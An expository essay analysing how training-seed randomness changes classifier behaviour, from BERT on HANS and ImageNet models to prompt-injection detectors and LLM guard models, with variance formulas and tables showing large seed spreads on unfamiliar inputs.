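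"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes training a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary photos averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same photos, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The size of the test set can't explain the larger spread, since both sets contain the same photos. Other kinds of damage increased the spread less. Changing the brightness, for instance, gave a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A larger model, pretrained on 300 million images before fine-tuning, varied less on pixelated photos (0.8 points) but more on photos with altered contrast (1.9 points, against 0.8 for ResNet-50), so scale and pretraining don't seem to remove the problem.

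*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports one of the widest gaps, in a speech recognition model fine-tuned with six seeds. The share of words the model got wrong varied across seeds by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training source, but by 8.57 points on recordings from another collection, Common Voice. None of the six runs had trained badly, and a seed's result on the held-out recordings did not predict its result on Common Voice.

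### One hundred runs of BERT

The most detailed study of this effect in a text classifier is McCoy, Min and Linzen's *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 100 times on the MNLI dataset, where the model has to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the classification head and the order of the training examples.

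On 9,815 new pairs from the same source, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The runs also made largely the same mistakes. All 100 were right on 6,526 pairs and all 100 were wrong on 526. On average, two runs gave the same answer 93.1% of the time.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a stress set that McCoy had helped to build from sentence templates. It targets three shortcuts that work well on MNLI. One of them is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This is often right, because pairs that share most of their words usually are implications in the training data. HANS includes pairs for which each shortcut gives the right answer and pairs for which it gives the wrong one. The table covers the pairs on which the word-overlap shortcut fails, with an illustration of each pattern:

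| Pattern | First sentence | Sentence it does not imply | Lowest accuracy | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The judge thanked the baker | The baker thanked the judge | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge near the baker thanked the poet | The poet thanked the baker | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Relative clause | The judge thanked the baker who the poet saw | The baker thanked the poet | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
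| Conjunction | The judge thanked the baker and the poet | The baker thanked the poet | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Passive | The judge was thanked by the baker | The judge thanked the baker | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

On the swapped sentences, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% across runs. One run labeled every such sentence as implying its reverse, while another run of the same recipe rejected about two thirds of these inferences. Someone who trained the model only once could have published either result as a finding about BERT.

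Even the best runs did poorly. Guessing would get 50% on these pairs, so a model that scores 66% only partly distinguishes who did what to whom. The seed mostly changed how strongly a model relied on the shortcut, and no seed eliminated that reliance. By contrast, all 100 runs failed on the passive sentences, so the cause of that failure is common to every run, and retraining with another seed would not fix it.

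Most of HANS showed little variation of either kind. When the word-overlap shortcut gave the right answer, all runs scored between 93% and 98%. When the other two shortcuts gave the wrong answer, accuracy averaged only 5% and 13%, with standard deviations of 2 and 4 points. Unfamiliar inputs therefore do not always produce a large spread across seeds. The spread is largest where the training data favour a shortcut without clearly ruling out the alternative.

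D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with their 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT-large. MNLI accuracy again varied little, from 83.4% to 84.4%, and its rank correlation with HANS accuracy was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. But models that ranked higher on MNLI also tended to rank higher on sentences with spelling mistakes, with a correlation of about 0.4.

### Do the runs end up in separate regions?

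Training is like walking downhill through a landscape where each location is a possible set of weights and the height is the loss. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this landscape has many low points that fit the training data equally well, so small random choices determine which one a run reaches. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the same 100 models to see whether those that behave differently lie in different valleys.

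They measured the loss at evenly spaced points αA + (1 − α)B on the straight line between the weights of two models, A and B, with α going from 0 to 1. If the loss never rises above what the losses at the endpoints would suggest, the two models share a valley; otherwise, a ridge separates them. They computed the height of the ridge for every pair, using only ordinary MNLI examples, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the models into two groups.

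The 12 models in the smaller group averaged 9.6% on the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads, against 30.1% for the other 88. The smaller group seemed to treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words. The larger group relied more on grammar, but this led to other mistakes, such as treating every clause in a sentence as implied by it.

However, most of the variation was between models in the same valley. Accuracy within the larger group still had a standard deviation of 11 points. Combining the group averages and standard deviations gives a total standard deviation of 12.3 points, in line with what McCoy and colleagues report, with only about 29% of the variance explained by group membership.

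The valleys are also connected. Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between the groups along which the loss on familiar data stayed nearly constant, so the ridge blocks only the direct route. The groups also weren't perfectly matched on familiar data. The larger one averaged 84.4% on MNLI and the smaller one 83.9%, and all 12 models in the smaller group scored at least one standard deviation below the larger group's average. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but much more pretraining, they found no clear groups, and the models did better on HANS.

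I would treat the two valleys as a fact about BERT on certain tasks, not a general explanation of seed variance. The more useful finding may be that a run's strategy can become fixed during training. Juneja and colleagues also trained 100 models to recognise duplicate questions and tracked them during training. Models near the border between groups sometimes crossed it, but those well inside a group moved closer to its centre, so training them for longer would not have changed their strategy.

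Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layers where the runs diverge. They built hybrids from the ten best and ten worst of McCoy's models on the word-overlap pairs, joining the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. A hybrid worked almost as well as the originals if the join was in the first three quarters of the network. When the join was later, mixing a good model with a bad one significantly reduced accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs, while mixing two of the same kind barely reduced it. The runs had apparently built similar representations of the sentences and then used them differently in the last few layers.

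This result also means that data similar to the training data contain more information about a model's behavior than the test score does. The models had almost the same accuracy on MNLI, but both the hybrids and the straight-line test separated them using only MNLI examples. Both methods require several models to compare. Brown and colleagues chose theirs from the extremes, so it is unclear how well hybrids would sort models in the middle.

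### Independent flips and shared movement

The coin-flip formula for the variance of accuracy assumes that items flip independently. Without that assumption, a second term appears. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a randomly chosen run gets item i right and 0 if it gets it wrong, so that pᵢ is the average of Cᵢ over all runs. A run's accuracy on n items is the average of its Cᵢ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its terms, and the variance of Cᵢ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so

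Var(accuracy) = (1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + (1/n²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ),

where the last sum covers all ordered pairs of different items. I will call the first term, which is the coin-flip variance, the independent part. The covariance term is the shared part. It is large when runs that get one item right tend to get many others right too.

How far the independent part falls below its ceiling, the square of the item-sampling error, depends on how much the items differ in difficulty. Let p be the average of the pᵢ, and let v be their variance across items, which is (1/n) Σ pᵢ² − p². Then

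(1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = (1/n)(p − (1/n) Σ pᵢ²) = (p(1 − p) − v)/n.

Since v cannot be negative, the independent part is at most p(1 − p)/n, and it reaches that limit only if every item is equally hard. In practice, runs agree on many items, so v is large and the independent part is well below the limit.

The shared part equals (1 − 1/n)·c, where c is the average covariance between two different items. It hardly depends on n, so a larger test set does not remove it. On a large test set, even a weak positive correlation between items is enough to make the shared part dominate. If all items have the same variance and the average correlation between them is r, the total variance is 1 + (n − 1)r times the independent part. With 1,000 items and r = 0.01, the total is about 11 times the independent part.

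The toy detector shows the shared part at its most extreme. If half of all seeds start with a − b = −0.6 and half with 0.6, the two kinds of run differ on 45% of verdicts for prompts where phrase and intent disagree, all in the same direction. On 1,000 such prompts, independent flips at that rate would give a standard deviation across seeds of 1.1 points, compared with the actual 22.6.

The real experiments fit this pattern. Average accuracy on the 1,000 HANS sentence pairs with subject and object swapped was 19%, so independent flips could produce a standard deviation of at most √(0.19 × 0.81/1,000), or 1.2 points. The standard deviation across the 100 BERT runs was 17 points. For the ResNet-50 runs, the limit on the 50,000 ordinary photos in the ImageNet test set is 0.19 points, and the observed standard deviation was 0.11. On the pixelated copies, the limit is 0.18 points, but the observed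 standard deviation was 2.4.

Comparing the spread with the limit needs only average scores. A better estimate is possible with a record of which items each run got right. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, gives the formula

σ² = n/(n − 1) × [Var(accuracy) − (1/n²) Σ Var(Cᵢ)],

and proves that it is an unbiased estimate of how much accuracy would vary between runs on an unlimited supply of items from the same source. The formula simply removes the independent part and rescales the rest, which leaves the average covariance c. It assumes that the test items are independent draws from that source. With only a few runs the estimate is noisy, and it can even come out negative.

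Jordan used it to compare two sizes of BERT, fine-tuning each 1,000 times on MRPC, the paraphrase task that Dodge and colleagues had also used. The test set has 1,725 items:

| Model | Standard deviation of test accuracy | After removing the independent part |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

The independent part is about 0.8 points for both models, so they were equally prone to chance flips on single items. These flips account for 93% of the variance for BERT-base. Jordan confirmed this by picking the 15% of runs with the best validation scores, which beat the average on the test set by only 0.09 points. For BERT-large, 86% of the variance reflects real differences in quality between runs. Failed runs are the likely reason, because fine-tuning often fails for this model on this task, and test accuracy varied by more than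 15 points.

### Predicting the independent part from one model

For tasks with two classes, Jordan also derives a way to predict the independent part without retraining. Let q be the share of runs that flag a given prompt. Suppose the runs are calibrated as a group, meaning that 30% of the prompts flagged by 30% of runs are really harmful, and so on for every other value of q. A random run then makes a mistake if it flags a harmless prompt, with probability q(1 − q), or misses a harmful one, with probability (1 − q)q. Its error rate on such prompts is therefore 2q(1 − q), while the variance of its verdict is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. Averaging over all n prompts gives an independent part of about

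(error rate)/2n.

The formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.35 points for a guard model that misclassifies 5% of 2,000 prompts. Its predictions closely matched the observed spread (R² = 0.996) on 511 two-class problems that Jordan made from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images.

The formula will probably be less accurate for fine-tuned language models. If runs are calibrated as a group, two of them should disagree on as many items as each gets wrong. McCoy's BERT runs got 16% of MNLI pairs wrong but disagreed on only 6.9%. Unlike the CIFAR-10 networks, which started from random weights, the BERT runs all started from the same pretrained model and shared many of its mistakes. The formula would overestimate how often such models' predictions change between runs.

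On unfamiliar data, calibration can fail completely. On sentence pairs that swap subject and object, an average of 81% of the BERT runs predicted entailment, although the first sentence never entails the second. The formula also covers only the independent part of the spread between runs, so a developer who applied it to a stress set would miss most of that spread.

### Stress sets full of similar items

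Stress sets give such variable results partly because of how researchers make them. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several language models with ten seeds each and split the variance on 15 test sets into the two parts. These are some of their results for BERT-base, in points of accuracy. The last column is the share of the variance that the independent part doesn't explain.

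| Test set | Standard deviation | Independent part alone | Shared part of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (familiar) | 0.24 | 0.18 | 44% |
| Harder pairs from a similar dataset | 0.40 | 0.30 | 44% |
| HANS, all patterns | 1.51 | 0.10 | 99.6% |
| Numerical reasoning | 3.76 | 0.33 | 99% |
| Quantities, text from real sources | 0.66 | 0.59 | 20% |
| Quantities, artificial text | 3.47 | 0.31 | 99% |

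The variance from items that change independently is modest on every set. Nearly all the extra variance on the unstable sets comes from items that change together across runs. Ten runs are too few for precise estimates, but the difference between 44% and over 99% is far too large to be explained by the small number of runs.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues attribute this to how the unstable sets were made, usually with rules or templates. A template produces hundreds of sentences with the same structure and much of the same vocabulary, so a model that misreads one will probably misread the rest. When they plotted the correlations between all pairs of items, the HANS plot had clear blocks that matched the templates, while the MNLI plot had none. The two sets about quantities are the most informative comparison, because both test reasoning with numbers but only one uses artificial text.

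Items from different templates can also be correlated. The most strongly linked pair of HANS items had different structures and different correct answers. In one, the premise began "Though the author encouraged the lawyer", which implies that the author did encourage the lawyer. In the other, the premise was that a lawyer believed some senators supported a manager, which does not imply that they did. Five runs got both items right and the other five got both wrong, giving a covariance of 0.278, the highest possible with ten runs.

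The HANS figure in the table is much smaller than the 12-point spread among McCoy's runs on the word-overlap pairs, because those pairs make up only a sixth of HANS and results on the rest are fairly stable. A 12-point spread on the pairs becomes about two points overall. Averaging over a varied stress set can hide large differences on one kind of input.

The shared part reflects real differences between runs, not just flaws in the test sets. A run that scores 0% on swapped sentences handles such sentences worse than one that scores 66%. But a template exaggerates how much this weakness matters overall, because it tests the same weakness hundreds of times. For a guard model, how much a weakness matters depends on the traffic. If the users of a security product keep asking similar questions about prompt injection, their prompts will be correlated in much the same way as the items in a template,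 and a single learned behaviour will determine whether most of them get through.

The instability also appears within a single run. Neighbouring checkpoints could differ greatly in accuracy on the numerical set while barely differing on MNLI. Exactly when to stop training is therefore another arbitrary choice with large effects on performance on unfamiliar inputs. Models other than BERT were also unstable. After adjusting for test set size, the standard deviation on the numerical set was 27 times that on MNLI for RoBERTa-large and 16 times for XLNet-large.

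### When the seed hardly matters

Seed variance on familiar data is arguably nothing to worry about. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. If each image flipped between correct and incorrect independently of the others, the standard deviation would have been 0.145 points. After removing this independent part, only 0.033 points of real variation remained.

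Jordan reached the same conclusion by dividing the 10,000 test images into two halves and comparing each run's scores on them. The runs in the top quarter on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other. A seed that seemed excellent had scored well by chance on those particular images and would do no better than the rest on new ones. On this view, a developer whose model will only be used on familiar data can train it once and ignore the seed.

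I think the argument is right for the overall accuracy of well-trained models. The most obvious exception is unstable or unfinished training. When Jordan trained the same network for only four epochs instead of 64, the real variation rose from 0.033 to 0.52 points. A learning rate that is too high has a similar but milder effect. Doubling it from the best value raised the standard deviation on the test set only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but increased the real variance fivefold. Fine-tuning often lasts just three epochs, so guard models may not always be trained well enough for the argument to apply. Zhou, Nie and colleagues estimate the shared part of the variation at 0.16 points for BERT-base on MNLI, which is several times the CIFAR-10 figure but still small in practice.

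Runs with similar overall accuracy can also differ on a small group of inputs. D'Amour and colleagues trained a classifier of skin conditions ten times. Accuracy varied more between runs for some skin types than it did overall, even though all the images came from the standard test set. Much of this was because each group had fewer images. For one of the four skin types they tested, the variation was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), but one such result in four tests is weak evidence. Still, if 1% of the toy detector's familiar prompts contain the trigger phrase without the intent, runs can classify those prompts in opposite ways and have almost the same overall score.

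The limit that matters most for guard models is distribution shift, and Jordan's own data show it clearly. After training an image classifier 1,000 times on ImageNet, Jordan estimated the real variation between runs on five test sets:

| Test set | Real standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard test | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, new photos collected in the same way | 0.071 points |
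| ObjectNet, objects in unusual settings | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R, including many drawings | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch, sketches | 0.257 points |

The same 1,000 models were nearly interchangeable on familiar photos but measurably different on sketches, where the variance was 57 times as large. None of these sets uses templates, so similar items cannot fully explain seed variance on unfamiliar data. The differences are still small in absolute terms, at about a quarter of a point on sketches, compared with 17 for BERT on swapped sentences. Distribution shift makes real differences between runs more likely, but their size depends on the shift.

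Jordan calls the cause unknown but cites a theory consistent with these results. The theory concerns logistic regression, a simple classifier much like the toy detector. Without pretraining, the weights on features that never appear in training stay at their random starting values, so the model's response to new data with those features depends on the seed. Sketches would have such features, but new photos collected in the same way would not.

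If this is right, different unfamiliar features should bring out the effects of different random weights, and a run that does well on one shift should have no advantage on another. Jordan found roughly this pattern. Scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketches, were weakly related across runs, with an R² of 0.14. For every other pair of test sets, R² was below 0.01. D'Amour and colleagues likewise found mostly weak correlations between language stress sets, except between some that probed the same weakness. The possibility that no seed is generally robust is a good reason to report each stress set separately, as Shire and Kim do for prompt-injection detectors. A run that raises few false alarms on harmless security questions may still be one of the worst at catching disguised attacks.

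## How much guard models vary across seeds

Shire and Kim found a similar pattern in a stronger encoder, DeBERTa-v3, which they trained with the same five seeds as the DistilBERT prompt-injection detectors. On ordinary test data, the DeBERTa-v3 detectors averaged an F1 of 0.988, with a seed spread of 0.0008. At a threshold of 0.5, a typical run flagged 274 (31.4%) of the 872 harmless security-related prompts from public collections, with a seed spread of 46 prompts (5.3 points). On the 1,848 harmless prompts in the ordinary test set, a typical run flagged 23, with a spread of two or three.

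Published spreads across seeds are mostly below one point for larger guard models. Some of the difference from smaller models is probably because larger models are more stable, but much of it depends on what each study measured.

### Two prompt-injection detectors

Both detectors trained on the same 27,093 prompts, of which 53% were attacks. DistilBERT trained for two epochs and DeBERTa for three. Each run kept the checkpoint with the best validation F1, so the seed could also affect how long the final model had trained.

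Shire and Kim chose the 872 prompts by topic from three public collections of chats and instructions, without looking at what any detector flagged. They wrote another 600 harmless prompts that borrow the wording of attacks, in eight groups such as security education, attack analysis and role-play. To test unfamiliar formats, they presented each of 333 harmless prompts of this kind in three ways: wrapped in JSON, padded with surrounding text, and placed after a line that looks like a system prompt. Another set has 405 attacks with disguised characters, such as digits in place of letters. The training data contain the same disguises, so this set is only slightly out of distribution.

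The table shows the share of prompts flagged at a threshold of 0.5, with the spread across seeds after the ±. The limit is √(p(1 − p)/n), the largest spread possible if each prompt's verdict varied independently between runs.

| Prompts | Number | DeBERTa-v3 | Limit | DistilBERT | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, ordinary test set | 1,848 | 1.24% ± 0.13 | 0.26 | 2.45% ± 0.47 | 0.36 |
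| Harmless, public collections | 872 | 31.4% ± 5.3 | 1.6 | 46.1% ± 6.4 | 1.7 |
| Harmless, written for the benchmark | 600 | 48.1% ± 8.6 | 2.0 | 48.4% ± 7.9 | 2.0 |
| Harmless, reformatted | 999 | 81.1% ± 6.2 | 1.2 | 78.3% ± 9.6 | 1.3 |
| Attacks with disguised characters | 405 | 98.7% ± 0.8 | 0.6 | 98.8% ± 0.6 | 0.5 |

On ordinary harmless prompts, DeBERTa's spread is half its limit, which is what independent flips on a few borderline prompts would produce. DistilBERT's spread is slightly above its limit, but five runs are too few to draw a conclusion from that.

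On the 872 prompts from public collections, DeBERTa's spread is more than three times its limit. Independent flips can therefore explain at most 9% of the variance, and the rest must come from groups of prompts that cross the threshold together. The spreads on the reformatted prompts exceed their limits by even more. Part of this excess arises because each prompt appears three times, but counting them as 333 prompts would raise the limits only to about 2.2 points. Labelling mistakes can't explain the spread either, since every run used the same labels.

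At least one of DistilBERT's published spreads must be wrong. Shire and Kim report a spread of 8.2 points for the two sets of harmless stress prompts combined, but the spread of a weighted average cannot exceed the weighted average of the spreads, which is 7.0 points here. The 6.4-point spread for public collections is probably right, because Shire and Kim found a similar spread of 6.2 points with thresholds tuned on validation data. The mistake is more likely in the figure for the 600 written prompts or in the combined figure, and an error in either would not affect the broader result.

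DeBERTa's figures are consistent, and its combined spread of 4.7 points is smaller than the spread on either set. This implies a correlation of only 0.03 between a run's strictness on one set and its strictness on the other. Five runs are too few to establish that the correlation is zero, but the result fits Jordan's finding that image classifiers that did well on one distribution shift had little or no advantage on another.

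DeBERTa flagged 91.8% of harmless prompts when they followed a line resembling a system prompt, 79.6% when they were padded and 71.9% when they were in JSON. The spreads across seeds were 7.1, 9.5 and 5.4 points, respectively. If a run's results on the three formats were unrelated, the spread of their average would be about 4.3 points. It was 6.2, so a run that flagged more prompts in one format tended to flag more in the others, as expected given that the underlying prompts were the same. The imitation system prompt caused the most false alarms in all five runs.

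### Where one domain varies and another does not

The domain tests in which DistilBERT missed most programming attacks used 250 harmless texts and 250 attacks for each of four domains. These are its results with their seed spreads, again at a threshold of 0.5:

| Domain | Harmless texts flagged | Limit | Attacks caught | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.2% ± 0.2 | 0.3 | 99.9% ± 0.2 | 0.2 |
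| Law | 25.4% ± 19.8 | 2.8 | 99.2% ± 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Finance | 1.0% ± 0.9 | 0.6 | 100% ± 0 | 0 |
| Programming | 2.9% ± 2.2 | 1.1 | 43.5% ± 15.1 | 3.1 |

The false-positive rate on legal text has the largest spread of any result in the study. Its standard deviation across five runs is 19.8 points, so the highest and lowest rates must differ by at least 36 points. Shire and Kim sensibly treat the 25.4% rate as evidence that the detector blocks too much legal text, not as a precise estimate of how much.

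The harmless legal texts all come from one collection of European Court of Human Rights cases, so they are probably similar in style. A run that happened to associate that style with attacks would flag many of them at once. This explanation is plausible but untested.

Recall on programming attacks varied nearly as much, with at least 27 points between the best and worst runs. Recall on legal attacks averaged 99.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. That is about the largest standard deviation possible for five runs with this average, so the high average hides one weaker run that must account for nearly all the missed attacks. The figures fit four perfect runs and one that missed ten attacks.

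The word-frequency detector, which uses logistic regression, had zero seed spread because its training problem has a single best solution, which it reached with every seed. It still flagged 46.2% of the 872 harmless prompts and 25.2% of the harmless legal texts, so a detector can be consistent across seeds without being accurate.

Confidence intervals in papers often leave out seed variance. Shire and Kim give a 95% interval of 28.8% to 34.2% for DeBERTa's average rate on the 872 prompts, calculated by resampling the prompts. This interval describes how the average might change with other prompts but the same five models. If rates are roughly normally distributed across seeds, the five runs imply an interval of about 25% to 38% for the average over all possible seeds. The rate in a sixth run could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 47%.

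### Small spreads in models with eight billion parameters

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, found much smaller spreads. Their guard model, ARBITER, adapts Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA. It writes a short argument that the prompt is safe and another that it is unsafe, then compares them to reach a verdict. They trained it separately on three collections of prompts (AEGIS2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat), with three seeds for each, and tested every version on all three collections.

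The same researchers later built LR-GUARD, which replaces the written arguments with 32 special tokens whose internal representations the model learns. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* reports results for the same datasets and the same three seeds. The table gives the seed spread in F1, on a scale of 100, for ARBITER and then LR-GUARD:

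| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 0.31 / 0.55 | 0.41 / 0.62 | 0.27 / 0.53 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.84 / 1.05 |
| ToxicChat | 1.08 / 0.51 | 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.39 / 0.42 |

The standard deviation across seeds ranges from 0.19 to 0.55 points when a guard model is tested on its own dataset, and from 0.10 to 1.08 points on other datasets. Averaging the variances and taking the square root gives 0.37 points for a model's own dataset and 0.63 for other datasets, so the variance is about three times as large on other datasets.

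That comparison mixes test sets of different sizes, so comparing models on one test set at a time is fairer. On WildGuardMix, models trained on other datasets varied two to three times as much as models trained on WildGuardMix itself. The pattern is weaker on the other two test sets, and on AEGIS2.0 the models trained on WildGuardMix varied least.

Individual cells in the table are unreliable because, with three runs, a 95% interval for the true spread extends from about half the estimate to six times it. The table as a whole suggests that a moderate increase in spread on unfamiliar data is likely, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

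The models lost accuracy on unfamiliar data. ARBITER trained on ToxicChat averaged 82.3 on the ToxicChat test set and 73.4 on WildGuardMix, where the spread across its three runs was only 0.58. Since all three runs fell by a similar amount, the cause is probably the training data or the base model, not the seed.

### What F1 can hide

The small spreads in F1 don't guarantee equally small spreads in false alarms. Let R be recall, F the false-positive rate, and k the number of harmless prompts in the test set for each harmful one. Then

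F1 = 2R/(1 + R + kF).

A stricter model catches more harmful prompts but also flags more harmless ones, and the two changes can cancel out in F1. One ARBITER model trained on WildGuardMix caught 92.2% of the harmful prompts in AEGIS2.0 and flagged 38.5% of the harmless ones, for an F1 of 81.9. The published rates imply that the test set has about 0.85 harmless prompts for each harmful one. At that ratio, a stricter model that caught 95.0% and flagged 43.2% would have the same F1. The model's F1 spread of 0.10 across seeds could therefore hide differences of several points in its false-positive rate.

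ToxicChat is a better check on false alarms because it has about 13 harmless prompts for every harmful one. The same ARBITER model caught 87.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged 5.2% of the harmless ones. Raising that false-positive rate by half a point would lower F1 by 1.7 points, and recall would have to rise by 3.4 points to offset that. Since F1 had a spread of 0.84 points, the false-positive rate probably varied by well under a point. This is good evidence that the 8-billion-parameter models treat ordinary harmless chat consistently.

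Neither the ARBITER paper nor the LR-GUARD paper shows how much results on harmless prompts that resemble attacks vary across seeds. The closest test in either paper is XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. ARBITER flagged 4.8% of the harmless questions and LR-GUARD flagged 4.0%. Those rates are much lower than the ones Shire and Kim found for their detectors, but each is a single figure without a spread. Repeated runs of the same recipe might all land near 4%, or some might flag far more.

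Both models also pick out the words that make a prompt harmful, and their scores on that task vary more across seeds. The spread in F1 reached 2.3 points for ARBITER and 2.7 for LR-GUARD. All the spreads above 1.1 points occurred on ToxicChat, including one for a model trained on that dataset. ToxicChat has so few harmful prompts that each one has a large effect on the score, so unfamiliar data cannot explain all of the increase.

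### One weak run against one new attack

A guard model can also vary little across seeds on most new attacks but a great deal on one. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooking Up Risks*, trained FoodGuard-4B to detect requests for help in making food dangerous. They started from the guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B and updated all of its weights for 104 steps. The training prompts used three kinds of jailbreak, or ways of disguising a harmful request so that an AI system will answer it.

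The test used 1,062 new harmful questions. Luo and colleagues disguised each one with the three familiar jailbreaks and five unfamiliar ones, and added 500 harmless questions. The harmless questions were the same in both tests, so only the attacks were out-of-distribution. They report results for each of three seeds:

| Result | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Seed spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
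| Accuracy, familiar attacks and harmless questions | 99.24% | 99.08% | 99.67% | 0.31 |
| Accuracy, new attacks and harmless questions | 97.64% | 99.74% | 99.86% | 1.25 |
| Recall on one new attack, T2I Prompt | 90.30% | 99.62% | 100% | 5.49 |
| Harmless questions let through | 100% | 98.20% | 99.00% | 0.90 |

Most of the difference comes from T2I Prompt, a jailbreak based on attacks against image generators. The model trained with seed 42 missed 103 of these 1,062 prompts, while the other two missed four and none. These were three quarters of the seed 42 model's 137 errors in the test with new attacks. If prompts flipped between caught and missed independently of one another, the spread across seeds on this attack would be at most 0.55 percentage points, a tenth of the actual spread.

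The seeds' results on the familiar attacks did not predict their results on the new ones. On TAP, the hardest familiar attack, one language model repeatedly rewrites a request until another answers it. Seeds 42 and 43 missed almost the same number of TAP prompts, 27 and 25. Seed 43 had the lowest overall accuracy on the familiar test but nearly the highest on the new one.

The model trained with seed 42 may be more lenient than the other two, since it raised no false alarms on the harmless questions, compared with nine for seed 43 and five for seed 44. But leniency alone would not explain why it did about as well as seed 43 on TAP and so much worse on T2I Prompt.

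Luo and colleagues cautiously chose seed 42 for their main results because it had the lowest accuracy on new attacks. If they had trained only with seed 44, they could have reported perfect detection of T2I Prompt.

### What separates large spreads from small ones

As on HANS, averaging over different kinds of input hides much of the variation. FoodGuard-4B's spread of 5.5 points on T2I Prompt falls to 1.25 points on a test that also includes four other attacks and the harmless questions. DistilBERT's spread of 19.8 points on legal text would fall to about five in an average over the four domains. The figures for ARBITER and LR-GUARD cover whole benchmarks with many topics. WildGuardMix, for example, has more than a dozen categories of harm, from copyright violations to cyberattacks. Scores in some categories may vary much more across seeds than the overall score, but the papers report results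 by category for only one seed.

The share of texts a model flags also has little room to vary across seeds when the average is near 0% or 100%. DistilBERT flagged an average of 0.16% of harmless medical texts over five runs, so no single run could have flagged more than 0.8%. In the PIDS-Bench results, spreads above 7.5 points occurred only on sets where runs flagged an average of between 25% and 80% of the prompts. But an intermediate average does not guarantee variation. The word-frequency detector flagged nearly half of the harmless prompts from public collections, and it flagged the same ones in every run.

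In most of Shire and Kim's tests, results varied more across seeds on harmless inputs than on attacks. The detectors' recall on six familiar types of attack had spreads of at most 1.1 points, while their false alarm rates on the harmless stress prompts had spreads of five to ten points. But FoodGuard-4B showed the opposite pattern, varying little on harmless questions and a lot on one type of attack. DistilBERT's recall on programming attacks also varied widely. Whether the training data make the right answer clear probably matters more than whether an input is harmless, as McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs suggested. A detector trained on thousands of attacks but few harmless discussions of attacks has little to guide it in classifying such discussions.

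Model size may matter, but these studies don't isolate its effect. DistilBERT is smaller than DeBERTa and had larger spreads on reformatted prompts (9.6 points against 6.2) and in F1 across the four domains (2.1 against 1.0). With five runs each, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The much larger ARBITER and LR-GUARD varied less than either, but they also had different training data, a different task and broader tests. FoodGuard-4B also has billions of parameters, but one of its runs was weak on one attack.

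Islam and colleagues found a hint that model size affects generalisation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of ARBITER on ToxicChat, and it scored 60.2 on AEGIS2.0, compared with 80.1 for an 8-billion-parameter version. The larger version's seed spread on that test was only 1.1 points, so an unusually good seed is unlikely to explain the gap. They report no spread for the smaller version, so an unusually bad seed might explain it.

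### Spread and the size of the shift

The distance between training and test data probably matters as well. ARBITER's test sets all consist of requests to an AI system and use the same two labels, so training on one and testing on another is a fairly mild shift. Training a detector on chat prompts and testing it on court cases is a larger one. These comparisons also change the model and the type of text, so they can't isolate the effect of distance.

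Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) varied the distance more systematically in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. These probes predicted whether the model's answer was correct, not whether a text was harmful, so the results are only indirect evidence about guard models.

Stacey and colleagues scored the probes by how well they picked out unreliable answers, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B with five seeds and tested them on SciQ, a set of science questions. The training data came from SciQ itself, from a mixture of other datasets, or only from datasets for a different task.

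| Training data | Probe on middle layer | Probe on last layer |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.57 ± 0.03 |
| Mixture of other datasets | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 0.08 ± 0.12 |
| Different task | 0.29 ± 0.10 | −0.02 ± 0.18 |

For both probes, the seed spread grew as the training data became less like the test data, roughly tripling for the middle layer and rising sixfold for the last layer. The language model was frozen, so all of this variation came from training a small classifier on fixed inputs. The choice of layer barely mattered on familiar data but affected the average and the spread on unfamiliar data.

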